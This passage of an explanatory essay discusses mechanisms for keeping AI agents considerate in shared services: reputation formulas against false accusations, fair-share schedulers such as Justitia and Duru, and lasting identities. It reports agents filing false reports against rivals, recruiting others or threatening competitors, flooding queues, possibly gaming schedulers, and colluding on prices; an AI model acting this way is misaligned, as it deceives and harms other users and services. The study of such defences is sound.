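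An agent could exploit this by mixing true reports with false ones. After ten of each, its reputation would still be 12/23, or about 0.52. In the stricter version, each false report therefore counts more than the one before:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

If k is 3, ten true and ten false reports lower an agent's reputation to about 0.07. A new agent's reputation drops from 2/3 to 1/3 after its first false report and to 1/6 after its second.

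Ye and Steinhardt scored each method by comparing the share of violators it removed with the share of compliant agents it removed. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher scores are better.

| Setting and bad agents | Remove all reported | Check first | Check and remove false reporters | Basic reputation | Stricter reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, bad training | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
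| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Chatbots, bad training | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Fishery, bad training | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |

No method was always best, but the stricter reputation system was the most dependable. It came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations, including six with agents that had hints or orders to abuse reporting. Removing false reporters worked best in most of those six because the agents kept revealing themselves. The stricter reputation system's lowest score in any combination was 1.77, well above chance. A careful system can therefore withstand false reports that would ruin a careless one.

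The scores measure which agents were removed, not how many fish were left. Removing any agent from a fishery reduces the catch, so a system that removed innocent agents could still save the fish. The experiment also tested obedience to written rules rather than an informal courtesy the agents already practised.

Among agents, reporting replaces the disapproval that people face when they jump a queue. Few people want to tell off a queue-jumper, but an agent can report one with almost no effort and may gain by getting rid of a rival. A system that relies on agents' reports will therefore get plenty of them, but has to check whether they are true.

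Those checks need computing power and access to the accused agent's activity, which could include private details of its user's plans. Mistakes can also shut people out of a service they need. And a group of agents could cooperate against outsiders. Ye and Steinhardt saw a few badly trained agents try to recruit others to file reports or threaten competitors.

### Fair shares of a busy server

A service can also schedule requests so that an agent gains nothing by being greedy. Suppose a server handles ten requests a minute. Ana's agent sends 90 requests at once, and Ben's agent sends ten a moment later. If the server handles them in order of arrival, Ana's requests finish after nine minutes and Ben's after ten.

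Now suppose the server alternates between the two users as long as both have requests waiting. Ben's requests finish after two minutes instead of ten, and Ana's after ten instead of nine. If Ana's agent sent 900 requests instead of 90, Ben's would still finish after two minutes. An agent can no longer delay others by sending more requests, which removes the main reason for the kind of flood Anthropic saw in its job queue.

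The Virtual Token Counter, a scheduler for language models, tracks how much service each user has received and gives priority to whoever has received the least. Engineers have long shared network connections in a similar way, but with language models they also have to allow for some requests taking far more work than others.

However, taking turns on a server can be a quicker way to be fair than sharing it equally at every moment. If two jobs would each take 100 seconds alone, and each gets half the server, both finish after 200 seconds. If the server does one job and then the other, the first finishes after 100 seconds and the second still finishes after 200.

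Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Justitia*, built a scheduler on this idea. The scheduler works out the order in which agents would finish if they shared the server equally, then serves them in that order with as much of the server as they can use. In a test with two agents merging documents, the average completion time fell from 210 to 166 seconds and neither agent finished later. In a larger test with many kinds of agent, the average completion time was 57.5% lower than with the Virtual Token Counter. About 8% of agents finished later, by less than 10% on average.

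The scheduler has to predict how much work each agent will need, so Yang and colleagues trained a small model on 100 past runs of each type of agent. If the scheduler tends to run small jobs first, an agent loyal to its user could be tempted to split a large job into several that look small.

*Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem, in which one agent starts many helpers. Its system, Duru, measures fairness against an equal share for each job. If three jobs share 12 processors, each job is entitled to four. A job with eight helpers then gets half a processor per helper, so starting more helpers doesn't increase its total share.

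Duru tracks how far each job has fallen behind its fair share and gives priority to those furthest behind, without needing to predict how long a job will take. This matters because efficient servers can be very unfair. To save work, a server may keep an agent's data in memory while the agent uses another tool, which leaves less room for agents that are still waiting. In one test, a system that did this completed 3.5 times as much work as a simple queue, but the 99th percentile of delay relative to a fair share rose from 3.5 to 25.5.

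Across 15 combinations of models, tasks and hardware, Duru reduced this measure of the worst delays by an average of 44.4% compared with an existing system, while completing between 91.8% and 127.4% as much work. In one combination, the worst delays grew because some agents were sending very long texts that slowed down everyone else's. In a simulated replay of 48 hours of coding-agent traffic, 97.4% of jobs under Duru finished within five times the time they would have taken alone, compared with 93.4% under the best existing system tested.

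With fair scheduling, agents don't need to hold back voluntarily. The scheduler also keeps track of whose turn it is, which Yao and colleagues' agents often failed to do. Unlike reporting, fair scheduling doesn't require agents to accuse each other, and even a completely selfish agent has to accept its share. But these studies were about computing time and didn't test whether agents learned to be more considerate elsewhere.

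Giving every user an equal share can be inconsiderate when some requests are more urgent than others. A person in a queue might let someone who is about to miss a train go first, but a scheduler that treats all jobs alike wouldn't. A service could let users mark urgent requests, though loyal agents might then mark everything as urgent. Cloud companies partly solve this by charging for priority. Microsoft's Azure, Google and Amazon sell priority service, as Lee and colleagues describe, but a user who needs an answer quickly and can't afford it has to wait.

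A restaurant can't divide its last table the way a server divides its time, but it could collect requests for ten minutes and then draw lots, with one entry for each diner. An agent that sent 30 requests a second would have no better chance than one that sent a single request. Both the draw and fair scheduling would need a way to tell which requests came from the same user. Duru gives equal shares to jobs rather than users, so someone who starts nine of ten jobs is entitled to nine tenths of the server.

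### Identities that last

Sanctions also depend on identifying the offender. A restaurant can turn away a customer who keeps cancelling only if it recognises that customer next time. This often works with people because a face or a name is hard to change, but someone can delete an agent and start an identical one under another name within seconds.

Under the stricter reputation system's formula, if k is 3, an agent that has filed one false report needs six accurate ones to get back to its starting reputation of 2/3. It needs 18 after two false reports and 36 after three. An agent that could return under a new name would start again at 2/3 without filing any accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt didn't let agents do this, and they suggest that future work test groups whose membership changes.

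Designers could give newcomers less trust, but this can do more to exclude ordinary users than to stop people who run many copies of an agent. If every new agent started with a trust level of 1/6, the system would need reports from four of them before it checked anyone. A user who ran four copies could still get anyone checked, while an honest newcomer with one agent could not do so alone.

An agent can also change while its name stays the same, because its developer may replace the model behind it or its user may add a sentence to its instructions. In Rehm's experiment, a single sentence shifted agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves from one extreme to the other. An agent's good record may therefore be weak evidence of how it will behave in the future.

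Both problems are smaller if the record belongs to the person or company the agent works for. A diner can make a hundred copies of an assistant, but what each copy does still goes on the diner's record. The diner then has a reason to choose a considerate assistant, or at least to tell it not to hold five tables. A lasting identity for principals gives strangers, who usually don't expect to meet again, a reason to be considerate.

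The record could also belong to the company that provides the agent, much as people judge Waymo by all of its cars. Genasci Smith and colleagues want authorities to be able to identify and register agents, trace what they do across platforms, and decide who is liable for harm. Warner's draft would have providers register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Regulators could then hold a company responsible, but a restaurant couldn't use the registration to find out which diner had made the phantom bookings. If the restaurant blocked all of the company's agents, it would also turn away customers whose agents had behaved well.

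Tracing reduces users' privacy. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent with access to many parts of someone's life could work out their health, financial problems or immigration status. Anyone who could follow that agent across websites might learn the same things. For most courtesies, a site only needs to recognize a returning user, so people could have a separate lasting pseudonym for each site, as long as someone trustworthy checked that nobody had two for the same site.

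People without the right documents might still be unable to get a pseudonym. The same could happen to people who run open-source agents such as OpenClaw on their own computers, if sites accepted only agents from registered companies. A site could offer these people a slower queue or a phone number instead of refusing them.

Lasting identities can also help agents collude. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, sellers' agents kept prices higher when both could see each other's past prices than when only one could. Agents that recognised each other on a booking site could leave the best tables to regular partners and shut out everyone else. A restaurant may therefore want to know which diner each agent works for but keep that information from the other agents.
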